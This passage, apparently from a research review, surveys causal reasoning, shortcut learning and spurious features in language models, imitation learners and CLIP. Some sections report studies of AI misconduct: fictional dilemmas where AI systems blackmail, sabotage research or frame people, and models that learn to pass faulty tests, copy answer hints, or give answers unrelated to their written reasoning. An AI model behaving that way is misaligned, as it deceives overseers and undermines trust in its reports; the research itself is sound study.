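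The result depended heavily on the examples. Lampinen and colleagues wrote ten candidate prompts for each condition and kept the one that worked best on games with the familiar properties. When the player in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the right property, Chinchilla's performance dropped, and it dropped drastically if texture was the missing property. Texture came last in the order, so those examples never showed anyone trying it. The experiment is best read as early evidence that text prediction can produce this ability. Chinchilla is far behind current models, so its scores don't measure what current models can do.

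### What text can teach

In a 2022 debate, one side argued that a model would probably learn about causes simply by predicting enough human writing. People write about general principles, such as that correlation isn't causation and that causes come before their effects. They also write about particular facts, such as that the moon causes tides. To predict the text well, a model has to learn both, and it could then use them to estimate what would happen if it began to act. Similarly, most people know science from books and have never run a controlled trial.

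One reply was that people run experiments, starting as babies who drop things to see what happens, whereas a language model in training can't. This reply is weaker than it sounds, because dropping things teaches basic physics but little about noisy relations among three or more variables, which adults who haven't studied the subject often get wrong.

In a stronger reply, a skeptic accepted that models would learn to imitate human conversation about causes, but doubted that the ability would be robust. A model can do well on one kind of mathematics problem without being able to do mathematics, and the same could be true of causal reasoning. The skeptic also distinguished a model's behaviour from its internal reasoning, since a model might correctly explain why correlation isn't causation and still base its own predictions on a shortcut.

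Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, go further and argue that language models cannot be causal at all. Their example is that altitude affects temperature, a fact about the physical world that people have also written down many times. A model trained on that writing can learn to associate the question with the right answer without representing the mechanism. They conjecture that language models do this whenever they answer a causal question correctly, and their tests suggested that the models of the time were weak even at reciting such facts.

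Lampinen and colleagues reply that nobody should assume this, because their agent used a causal link that was absent from every training graph. Their result shows what imitating experiments can achieve in a small simulation, but not that a large language model's answer about altitude is more than recitation.

Reciting known causal facts may often be enough to avoid shortcuts. Someone choosing between the heater's dial and the thermometer needs to know only that heaters warm rooms and thermometers don't. A model that has stored this fact could drop the spurious feature without doing any causal reasoning. Recitation would not help with a newly discovered protein, or with variables called A, B and C.

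### Tests with unfamiliar variables

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, built a test called Corr2Cause that a model can't pass by reciting memorized facts. Each question contains a closed system of two to six variables labeled with letters, a list of which variables correlate and which are independent, and a proposed causal relation. The model must decide whether that relation holds in every causal graph that fits the list.

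Suppose that A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. The only graph that fits is A → C ← B, so we can infer that A directly causes C. Now suppose instead that all three correlate with one another, but A and B are independent once we know C, as with the heater's dial (A), the temperature (C) and the thermometer (B). The dial does directly cause the temperature, but we can't infer that from these relations alone, because two other graphs fit them equally well.

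Jin and colleagues tested 17 models, including several based on BERT and several versions of GPT-3, and all did little better than guessing. Accuracy would be a misleading measure on this data set, because only 18.6 per cent of the proposed relations follow, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 81 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on more than 200,000 examples raised the scores, but the models had learned a shortcut, and the improvement didn't carry over to questions with renamed variables or reworded sentences.

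The task is difficult partly because there is a lot to keep track of. The description of a six-variable system averages 435 tokens, and solving it means checking many independence statements in the right order. The PC algorithm, a standard procedure for inferring graphs from data, does this by linking every pair of variables, removing the links between independent pairs, and then working out which of the remaining links have a fixed direction. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) turned these steps into a fixed series of questions and gave the model one at a time, along with its earlier answers. This improved the results of five language models, and the improvement persisted when variables were renamed or statements reworded. The models could evidently carry out many of the steps, but they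 were following a method the researchers had supplied.

More recent work trains models on causal problems directly. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, generated 66,603 training problems of 18 types from random causal graphs with 3 to 10 variables. Some ask what we should expect after observing a value, others what would happen after an intervention, and others what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Each problem can appear as formulas, as a computer program or as a story. The table gives accuracy on new problems of the same 18 types, in per cent:

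| Model | Without this training | With this training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.2 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1 | 53.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.4 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.9 | not trained |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 37.3 | not trained |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.1 | not trained |

After training, each of the three small models scored higher than the much larger untrained model from the same family. GPT-5.4-mini got 58 per cent of questions about average effects right, but only 31 per cent of those asking for the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without its cause. On three kinds of yes-or-no question it was right only 33 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance if the two answers are equally common, so the format of the questions may have lowered its average. It is also a small model, so its scores are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

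The trained models also did better on seven existing tests, including Corr2Cause, where they beat models trained on earlier causal data sets by 8.1 per cent on average. Dai and colleagues found that variety in the types and forms of question was critical to performance beyond the training data. This is consistent with the result on graph structures and the failure of models fine-tuned on the uniform wording of Corr2Cause.

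Dai and colleagues also found a shortcut in their own problems. When they generated questions at random, 57.9 per cent of those about interventions and counterfactuals had the same answer as a simpler question. With the heater, for example, nothing confounds the dial and the temperature, so setting the dial to 3 and observing it at 3 lead to the same prediction, and a model that ignored the difference would still be right. Dai and colleagues removed many of these questions. A causal test that doesn't control for this shortcut can give high scores to models that only calculate ordinary probabilities.

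Even without such questions, these problems test only part of what an experimenter does. They give the model the causal graph and the probabilities, so it has to calculate consequences but not discover causes. GPT-5.5 fell well short of the best possible strategy in *CausalGame*, which does require discovery.

Test scores also don't show how a model reaches its answers. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, examined the internal workings of transformers with only 4,051 parameters. These models learned from sequences of symbols in which a common cause determines two effects, each of which matches the cause with a fixed probability. If that probability is 80 per cent and both effects are positive, the odds that the cause is positive are 4 × 4 to 1, a probability of about 94 per cent. In one of three sets of symbols, training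 never required the models to infer the cause from both effects, but they still did so much better than chance, though less accurately than in training. When Mohammadpour and Franke altered the internal quantity that tracked the evidence, the predictions changed roughly as they should under probability theory.

So prediction alone can teach a network to infer a hidden cause in a setting where it never practised that inference. But the network needn't represent the cause as a cause. The symbols came in random order and nobody intervened, so the data fit a chain from one effect through the "cause" to the other just as well as they fit a single cause of both effects.

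### Copying the wrong part of the scene

A record of expert behaviour shows what the expert did, but not which parts of the scene made the expert do it. An imitator that brakes when the brake light is on has mistaken a result of braking for a reason to brake. To see how common this mistake is, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in standard control tasks. In Atari games such as Pong, they showed the previous action as a small number in the corner of the screen.

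Imitators with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, those with it predicted the expert's recorded moves better but scored worse when they played. Testing on more recordings of the expert would therefore have favoured the wrong model. The previous action comes from the expert in the recordings but from the imitator during play, so one mistake leads to the next.

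De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier work on simulated driving. A model given the car's recent path predicted the driver's behaviour better than one without it, but when driving, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3).

Their remedy is to find out by experiment which inputs to ignore. They train a single network with random subsets of the inputs hidden, so that it can act on any subset. They either let it act with different subsets hidden and compare the rewards, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. The method took far fewer questions than DAgger, the usual method of asking an expert to correct an imitator, but it needs inputs already separated into meaningful variables.

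Later methods reduce the need for experiments by using more prior knowledge. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals only with the case where the misleading input is the previous action. Because it is known in advance what to remove, the method can work from recordings alone. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, intervene only on the state where each run starts. In the driving example, this could mean starting some runs with the brake light already on. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert, but they tested it on only two simple control tasks.

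The problem still occurs. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works in every training example.

The agent in the five-variable experiment avoided this problem for two reasons. During its experiments, the previous action reliably predicted the next one, because the expert worked through the variables in order. When the agent then pursued the goal, the right action depended on experimental results that differed between graphs, so no simple correlate would have predicted it well.

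### Mistaking its own actions for evidence

The expert in that experiment also chose its actions using only information that was in the agent's input. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows what goes wrong when the expert uses information the agent lacks.

A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In the records, every opened box contains the prize, so the model correctly learns that P(prize | box 1 opened) is 1, and the same for box 2.

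Now the model must choose a box without any information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random, for example box 1. If it treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it predicts with certainty that the prize is in box 1, although the true probability is one half. The correct quantity is P(prize | do(open box 1)), but the model used P(prize | box 1 opened). Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

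The error can grow over time. Suppose a doctor who knows the diagnosis gives the better of two treatments 90 per cent of the time. The better treatment works 60 per cent of the time and the worse one 40 per cent. A model that doesn't know the diagnosis tries treatment 1, which fails. How likely is it that treatment 1 is still the better treatment?

| Failures of treatment 1 | If the doctor chose it each time | If the model chose it without knowing |
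|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 86% | 40% |
| 2 | 97% | 31% |

The first row shows the situation before anyone has chosen a treatment. Each time the doctor chooses treatment 1, the odds in its favour rise ninefold, and a failure reduces them by only a third. This reasoning is correct for the doctor's choices, because the doctor must have had a reason to persist. But a model that applies it to its own choices becomes more confident in the treatment with every failure.

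Ortega and colleagues solve this by treating the model's past actions as interventions and only the results of those actions as evidence. In the table, this means using the last column. The calculation requires knowing the causal structure, in particular that the hidden fact came before the action and influenced the expert's choice. If choosing box 1 had put the prize there, the confident prediction would have been correct.

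A model that draws the wrong conclusion from its own choice makes a different mistake from one that brakes because the brake light is on, but *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats both as confounding. In the driving example, the previous situation and action influence both the light and the next action. In Ortega and colleagues' problem, the common cause is something that only the expert knew. Hiding the brake light solves the driving problem, but Ortega and colleagues' problem has no misleading input to hide.

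The delusion disappears if the model can observe what the expert knew or infer it from its other observations. Language models often lack this information, because the author of a text usually knows things that the text doesn't mention. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says the menu has cheeseburgers, is told that it has tacos, and later offers cheeseburgers again. In its training data, a statement about the menu would have come from somebody who had read the menu, so the model treats its own earlier guess as evidence when it generates what comes next.

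Recordings of experts are not enough to correct this in general. Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the model makes its own choices and an expert then provides the correct action, so that the model learns that its choices carry no hidden information. Many deployed language models receive some training on their own outputs. Lampinen and colleagues expect such training to make causal strategies more robust than passive learning alone, but their experiments didn't test this.

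## Can explanations single out the right feature?

An explanation can single out one of several features that predict the reward equally well, if it names the right one. In a simulated task where three features always occurred together during training, agents that learned to predict explanations relied on the named feature in 86 to 96 per cent of later tests. Adding reasons to a language model's training text can also change how it generalises, but the evidence for this is less clear-cut, and a model can write a good reason without acting on it.

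### An object that is unique in three ways

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) built tasks in which an agent must find the odd one out among four objects. In the simplest version, the agent sees an image of a small grid and chooses an object by walking onto it. It earns a reward only if it chooses the object that is unique in a single respect, such as being the only green one.

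In the confounded version, three objects have the same colour, shape and texture, and the fourth differs in all three. An agent that looks for a unique colour earns the same rewards as one that looks for a unique shape or texture. In the test, one object has a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while the fourth has no unique feature, so the agent's choice shows which rule it learned.

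The explanations were short sentences that either described the object next to the agent or gave a reason after the agent made a choice, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". In the confounded version, each group of agents got sentences about only one feature. The agents had to predict the sentences word by word and didn't receive them as input. The predictions came from an extra output connected to the same memory that determined the agents' actions. Prediction errors changed an agent's weights, as the rewards did, but the predicted words had no direct effect on its actions, and the agents didn't need explanations during the test.

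| Feature | Agents without explanations that chose by it | Agents trained on explanations about it that chose by it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

These figures are averages over three training runs per condition. The rule for earning rewards was the same in every condition, so the explanations account for the difference. Without explanations, the agents favoured colour, which Lampinen, Roy and colleagues describe as the simplest feature.

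### The missing 1.6 bits

Suppose the three rules are equally likely before training, so that choosing among them takes log₂(3), about 1.6 bits of information. By Bayes' rule, each rule's probability after training is proportional to its starting probability times the probability of the rewards under that rule. All three rules predict the same rewards, so each rule's probability stays at one third, even after a million more episodes. The rewards therefore contained no evidence for colour over the other rules, and the agents' preference for it must have come from their design and the way they learn.

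The explanations supply the missing information. Someone who understood English could get all of it from one sentence, but these agents started with no knowledge of language and needed many repetitions. They could learn which words went with which feature because colours, shapes and textures were recombined across episodes. A red object might be a triangle in one episode and a square in the next, so only its colour predicted the word "red".

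Predicting the word "striped" requires the agent to represent texture in its memory. The part of the network that chooses actions reads the same memory, so it can use texture more easily. In the terms used earlier for shortcuts, the explanations probably made one feature more available without making it more predictive. If so, the agent didn't have to understand the word "because". The agents in this experiment got both descriptions and reasons, so the results don't show whether descriptions alone would have been enough.

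Explanations that named the wrong feature would have steered the agent just as effectively. If the designers had wanted the agent to look for a unique shape but had written explanations about texture, its training would have been identical to that of the texture group, which chose by texture 86 per cent of the time. In this experiment, a program wrote the explanations from the objects' true properties, and the researchers chose which feature to name. In a real task, somebody has to know which feature is right. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues suggest using human annotators and warn that large pretrained models may be able to describe a scene without identifying what matters for the task.

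The task was also favourable because the agent could switch features without performing worse. In the heater example, learning to predict "the room is warm because the dial is high" might make the dial easier to use, but the main training objective would still favour the thermometer. Predicting explanations is therefore more promising against shortcuts that a network takes because they are easy than against shortcuts that lower its loss.

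### Why predicting worked and reading didn't

Explanations also helped in the ordinary task, where the rewards do identify the right answer. Agents with explanations chose correctly 91.3 per cent of the time on the grid and 92.7 per cent in a three-dimensional room, compared with 61.9 and 29.5 per cent for agents without them. On the grid, agents without explanations learned to use position and, in part, colour, but made little progress with shape or texture.

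Lampinen, Roy and colleagues tried several alternatives to find out what made the explanations useful:

- Sentences drawn at random from all possible explanations gave no benefit, so the gain didn't come merely from having something extra to predict.
- Sentences about the objects in the room that ignored what the agent was doing led to much slower learning.
- Reconstructing the whole image gave the agent far more to predict at every step, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for learning the task.
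- Practice at finding an object with a named property, such as "red", didn't noticeably speed up learning.

Giving the agents explanations as input didn't help either. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues think this is because an agent can ignore an input more easily than something it has to predict. When they used the same sentences as both input and target, the agent did worse than with targets alone, presumably because it could copy the sentence without working out the properties of the objects. They report these comparisons only for tasks in which the rewards contained enough information to find the right feature. The comparisons therefore show what helps an agent learn in those tasks, but not whether the same alternatives would single out the right feature when the rewards fit more than one.

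In a harder task, similar to the guessing game that Chinchilla played, agents had three experiments to find the relevant feature before a final choice. During training, some agents received explanations that named the relevant feature after each choice. These agents succeeded 96.9 per cent of the time on easy levels and 90.5 per cent on hard ones, where they had to change one object and then pick a different one that the change had made unique. Agents without explanations stayed at about 24 per cent on both. The reasons in the explanations were essential on the hard levels, where agents that got only descriptions of objects learned nothing.

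### The same result from recordings

These agents learned by trial and error. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues repeated the confounded task with agents that learned by imitating recordings of an expert instead. The recordings are ambiguous in the same way as the rewards, because an expert looking for a unique shape and one looking for a unique colour would always pick the same object. Agents that also learned to predict explanations again chose almost perfectly by the feature that the explanations named.

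The effect therefore doesn't depend on the agent acting during training, which makes it more relevant to language models. But the agents learned from thousands of uniform sentences about one feature, while ordinary text contains competing explanations of varying quality.

### Marking the relevant words or pixels

The missing information can come in a form other than a sentence. In *CAT*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to predict lung cancer risk from a list of attributes. In the training data, an irrelevant attribute such as clothing size always rose and fell with a relevant one such as weight, but the test data had no such link.

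People marked the causally relevant words in a few examples, and an assistant language model marked the rest. Han and colleagues then added a penalty to the training loss based on attention, the numbers that determine how much a model draws on each earlier word. For each position with marked words, the penalty was

max(0, α − C/N)

where C is the average attention to the marked words, N is the average attention to the other words, and α is the required ratio. If α is 2 and the marked words get only 1.5 times as much attention as the others, for example, the penalty is 0.5.

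On one version of the task, the method raised Llama-3.1-8B's out-of-distribution accuracy from 64.5 to 90.5 per cent. On a harder version, a smaller Qwen model's result rose from 25.4 to 55.9 per cent. These are the most striking cases, and Han and colleagues report an average improvement of only 5.76 per cent across the whole benchmark. The method also depends on the marks being right, just as the odd-one-out task depends on the explanations naming the right feature.

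How the training uses an explanation matters too. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (Tao and Shokri, 2025) uses images with the relevant region highlighted. Earlier methods added to the ordinary loss a penalty for relying on the wrong region, but the two terms could push the weights in opposite directions, and such methods often did no better than training on labels alone. Tao and Shokri's method instead alternates between learning the labels and matching the model's internal features to those of the highlighted region.

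They trained networks on 100 pictures of triangles pointing up or down, then tested them on pentagons cut from the middle of triangles. Average accuracy was 85.5 per cent with the new method, 67.3 per cent with labels alone and 60.5 per cent with an older explanation method. But with 1,000 training pictures of foxes and cats, 90 per cent of them from one class, the new method scored 82.5 per cent on a related test, slightly below the 83.4 per cent for labels alone.

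### Do reasons improve language models?

Language models have already learned what the words in an explanation mean, so they should need fewer repetitions than the odd-one-out agents, but early results were mixed. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues cite work by Hase and Bansal that found no improvement from having language models predict explanations. Later work by Ludan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on explanations made models more robust to spurious correlations.

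In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and relevance. They trained one version on ratings alone and another on ratings plus explanations written by other language models. Explanations improved the results in all 18 combinations of data set and quality.

Some of this gain had nothing to do with reasons. In a follow-up on naturalness, Shah, Cogill and colleagues replaced each explanation with words drawn at random from the whole set of explanations. Averaged over seven test sets, the squared error was 0.0179 with ratings alone, 0.0160 with the random words and 0.0124 with real explanations, so about a third of the improvement remained when the text made no sense. They suggest that the extra words reduce overfitting. Their data contained no deliberately confounded features,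 so the experiment doesn't show that explanations made the model switch from a spurious feature to a core one.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, come closer to testing that. They tested models in fictional dilemmas where an AI system could reach its goal by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. A training example in which the model declines to do so fits both the rule "act ethically" and the rule "avoid this particular kind of trap".

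The table gives the average rate of misconduct for Claude Sonnet 4 after further training on different data.

| Further training | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | About 3% |
| The same approach with about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
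| The advice data without the final rewriting of responses | 19% |

The comparison between 15 and 3 per cent is the most relevant, because the model declined to misbehave in both sets of examples. To get responses with more reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model extra instructions about things such as honesty and respect for rules, then removed the instructions before training. The instructions could also have changed the tone, caution or quality of the responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding reasons to the same answers. The final rewriting of the advice has the same problem, because it brought the whole response closer to Anthropic's written account of the values it wants Claude to have.

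The advice data provide better evidence about generalisation. In these conversations the user faces the dilemma, so the model never practises acting well in one, yet its own conduct improved. It also had the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misconduct on measures further from the training data. We would expect this pattern if the reasons taught a general rule and the actions alone taught a narrow one, although the two data sets differed in many other ways.

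Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's intended values and on stories about AI systems behaving well, which reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. They don't know which parts of the stories are necessary, and they caution that these methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

### Correct answers with bad reasons

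If a model can learn a better rule from reasons than from answers alone, it should also be able to learn a worse one from them. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, using programming tasks where a model could pass a faulty test by writing code specially for that test. They used a prompt that encouraged GPT-4o-mini to cheat in this way, but kept only the responses with honest solutions. They then removed the prompt and fine-tuned models on those responses.

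GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o cheated more after training on examples that contained only honest solutions. The written reasoning in those examples plausibly explains the increase, because it trained the models to reason about the tests even when the solution was honest. Half of the examples mentioned a test case, and 32 per cent stated an intention to pass the tests.

The data set had only 146 examples, though the researchers checked many of them by hand and removed two or three dishonest solutions that their automatic judge had missed. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. The result depended on the starting model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often before the training, cheated less after it. But every model cheated more after this training than after training on data that kept the original prompt.

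A commenter proposed training on the final answers without the reasoning, and Azarbal agreed that this would be a valuable comparison. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the stated reasons and how much from other traces of the prompt in the solutions.

### Stating one reason and acting on another

The odd-one-out agents produced words and actions through separate outputs, and nothing in the design forced the two to agree. The connection is more direct when a language model writes its reasons before its answer, because the answer can depend on those reasons. But it doesn't have to. When Fu and colleagues replaced the written reasoning with random steps, some models' answers stayed the same.

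*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that earned a reward whenever its answer matched the most common answer among its own attempts. On a chemistry problem, it correctly worked out that 68.4 grams of sugar were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 on a physics problem after deriving the right formula. Both responses earned the full reward because answering 0 every time guaranteed agreement. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model had learned to solve these problems.

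The mismatch is harder to notice when the final answer is correct. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a model trained on mathematics problems whose prompts included the answer as a hint. The model learned to copy the hint, and it failed when the researchers removed the hint or made it wrong. Such an intervention can reveal what the answer depends on even if the written reasoning looks sound. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) also warns that reasoning can appear correct when the underlying computation relies on a loophole. In its experiments on two reasoning tasks, training accuracy rose sharply while test accuracy stagnated or fluctuated.

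The values a model states can also vary with the wording of the question. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's values, and the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this difference.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that models take such shortcuts because training rewards only the final answer, so a correct guess gets the same credit as a derivation. It proposes penalising bad methods as well as wrong answers. But if the penalty depends only on the written reasoning, a model could avoid it by writing a better derivation while still getting the answer from the hint.

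## Do captions, prompts and instructions reduce reliance on spurious features?

Text can reduce reliance on a spurious feature if it adds information that the other inputs lack and training rewards the model for using it. Captions helped image models mainly by making it possible to train on more varied pictures. In a direct test, describing a shortcut in the training prompts worked well, but only if the description was accurate, and the model used the shortcut again when it was given the same prompt after training. Robot models often fail to follow a new instruction in a familiar scene.

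### Text as an environment label

An ordinary classifier estimates P(y | x), the probability of a label y given an input x. Language conditioning adds a text c, so the classifier estimates P(y | x, c). If the text names the environment, it serves as an environment label. In the heater example, suppose each reading comes with the words "good thermometer" or "poor thermometer". The model can then learn the best weight for each kind of home. It still uses the spurious feature, but its error is lower in both kinds of home than the causal rule's.

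Text can also describe an environment that was absent from training. A model that can interpret "this thermometer reads one degree too high" could in principle subtract the degree, even if it has no data from that home. The label "home 37" would be useless without such data.

In the ice cream example from *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis* (2022), naming the town shows whether the 77 or the 45 per cent rate applies. Stating the weather shows whether the rate is 90 or 25 per cent, and those two rates stay correct even after an employer makes shorts part of the uniform.

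To work out the effect of wearing shorts, the model also needs the rates for people who aren't wearing them. Suppose shorts have no effect, so that in the same weather people buy ice cream equally often with and without them. In the first town, the model would then find these rates:

| Text supplied | In shorts | Not in shorts | Apparent effect of shorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "First town" | 77% | 38% | 39 points |
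| "First town, sunny" | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| "First town, not sunny" | 25% | 25% | 0 |

The apparent effect equals the true effect only if the text covers every confounder. Suppose half of the people go to the beach on sunny days, where everyone wears shorts and 96 per cent buy ice cream. Of those who stay away, 60 per cent wear shorts, and 80 per cent buy ice cream whether or not they wear shorts. On sunny days, the share who buy ice cream is still 90 per cent among people in shorts, but is now 80 per cent among everyone else. If the text gives only the weather, shorts therefore appear to raise ice cream purchases by 10 percentage points, although they still have no effect.

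### Captions and CLIP

People who caption their photographs rarely have confounders in mind, but captions are plentiful. CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures with text from the web. It has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for a text. Training takes a batch of n pairs and computes a similarity score for every combination of image and text. For the first image, the loss is

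loss = −log( e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ)) )

where s₁ is the image's score with its own caption and the other scores are with the captions of other images. A matching loss runs from each caption to the images. To classify a picture, the user writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cow", and picks the one with the highest score.

Recognising the pasture rules out captions that fit only a different background, so it lowers this loss, just as recognising the cow does.

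Yet CLIP's accuracy fell unusually little on new kinds of pictures. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of its test set, while CLIP lost only 6. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) asked whether language was the reason. They measured effective robustness, a model's accuracy on the new pictures minus the accuracy expected of an ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet score. If ordinary models that score 75 per cent on ImageNet typically score 63 on the new pictures, a model that scores 75 and 69 has an effective robustness of 6 points.

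They first held the images fixed and varied the language. Many ImageNet pictures come from the photo site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They trained one set of models on these pictures and captions, the way CLIP is trained, and another on the same pictures with their class labels. The caption-trained models followed roughly the same trend as ordinary ImageNet models, so the captions added little or no effective robustness.

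Fang, Ilharco and colleagues then kept varied images and removed most of the language. They trained a network on 15 million images without text, then fine-tuned it on class labels found by searching the captions for class names. The network matched the accuracy of CLIP training without using a language model. They conclude that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from the variety of its images. Language helped indirectly, because nobody had to sort the images into classes first.

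This is strong evidence about the captions people actually write, such as "A Phone Call at Night", but weaker evidence about captions written to separate an object from its surroundings, because the experiment didn't include any. The caption-trained models were also poor classifiers, with at most 31.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. Most of the new test pictures, such as sketches and artistic renditions, don't reverse any particular spurious correlation.

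Tests that do target backgrounds found that CLIP was sensitive to them. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) used Waterbirds to measure CLIP's accuracy on the same birds against different backgrounds. CLIP recognised 88.3 per cent of water birds on water but 70.1 per cent on land. It recognised 99.1 per cent of land birds on land and 90.5 per cent on water. A variant trained on only 12 million image-text pairs was less sensitive to the background, so the amount of training data alone didn't determine sensitivity.

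A model can also learn the shortcut when its last layer is trained. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared accuracy on pictures where a class's usual spurious features were prominent with accuracy on pictures where they were not. Keeping CLIP's image network fixed and fitting a new last layer on ImageNet significantly reduced effective robustness. Retraining the last layer on balanced data can reduce reliance on spurious features, but here the last layer learned to use them from unbalanced data.

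CounterAnimals, a later dataset of natural photographs designed to challenge CLIP models, shows animals against common and uncommon backgrounds. The models' accuracy was more than 5 percentage points lower on the uncommon backgrounds in every case that *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) examined. The paper also tested models on the animal isolated from its background, and the gap stayed at around 10 points for one model and 6 for another. Removing the background should have closed the gap if the background were its only cause.

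*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by hiding groups of pixels and measuring how the predictions changed. It attributed the errors to unusual viewpoints, differences in scale and confusion between similar species. A benchmark of natural photographs can't easily hold these factors constant, since an animal in an unusual place may also be further from the camera. The original result is therefore a correlation between background and error, which both later studies tested with an intervention.

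Classifying by text also creates new problems. *From What to How* (2025) found more than 220 failures in CLIP models, some of which came from words. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and writing inside a picture can mislead the model about what the picture shows. CLIP was more robust than ordinary linear classifiers to spurious visual features, but much worse with ambiguous words and writing inside pictures. More detailed prompts helped with some kinds of failure more than others. All of this evidence concerns CLIP and its relatives, so it doesn't establish how far the large multimodal models of 2026 share these weaknesses.

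### Naming the feature that matters

A designer who knows the core feature can name it. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (2022) describes a way to turn the name into a training signal. The designer writes a short description of the task, such as the names of the classes. For every training picture, a pretrained vision-language model produces a map of the regions that match the description. The classifier then trains on

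total loss = classification loss + λ · attention loss

where the attention loss is larger when the classifier relies on other regions than those on the map, and λ sets how much this counts. The classifier needs no change to its design, and nobody has to mark the pictures by hand.

The word "lungs" might have been enough to direct the pneumonia network's attention away from the metal token. The method can't help when the spurious feature occupies the same pixels as the core feature, as colour does in Colored MNIST. It also inherits the mistakes of the model that draws the maps. If that model associates water birds with water, the map for "water bird" may include some of the lake.

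### Describing the shortcut during training

Inoculation prompting takes the opposite approach and describes the unwanted feature. The designer adds a sentence to the training prompts to request the unwanted behaviour or state the misleading pattern, and leaves the answers unchanged. The designer removes the sentence when the model is deployed.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on a spurious correlation. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small language model, to predict restaurant review scores from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all the others scored 0, 1 or 2. Each prompt listed the review's topics, which made the shortcut easier to learn. In the test data, reviews that mentioned ambiance had the lower scores.

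One example of the added sentence is "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The best of six wordings recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. The method also beat every tested alternative in a second version, where the misleading topic was food and the prompts didn't list the topics.

Stating a false rule in the prompt can keep a model from learning it, because training changes a model in proportion to its errors. If the prompt already leads the model to predict high scores for ambiance, the model has little left to learn about ambiance from the data. But the prompt doesn't determine whether the score is 3 or 4, so the model still has to learn that from the rest of the review. Gradient starvation works in much the same way, except that here the designer uses it to keep the model from learning the shortcut.

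Wichers and colleagues sketch a simple model of the effect:

change in default behaviour = k · (T − P)

T is the strength of the behaviour in the training answers. P is its strength in the untrained model's answers when the prompt is present. k is the share of the change from training that carries over when the prompt is absent. Suppose the training answers score 80 out of 100 for brevity, while the untrained model scores 20 without a prompt and 70 with a prompt that asks for brief answers. If k = 1, ordinary fine-tuning adds 60 points of brevity, and fine-tuning with the prompt adds only 10. A prompt about something else leaves P at 20, so fine-tuning with it still adds 60 points.

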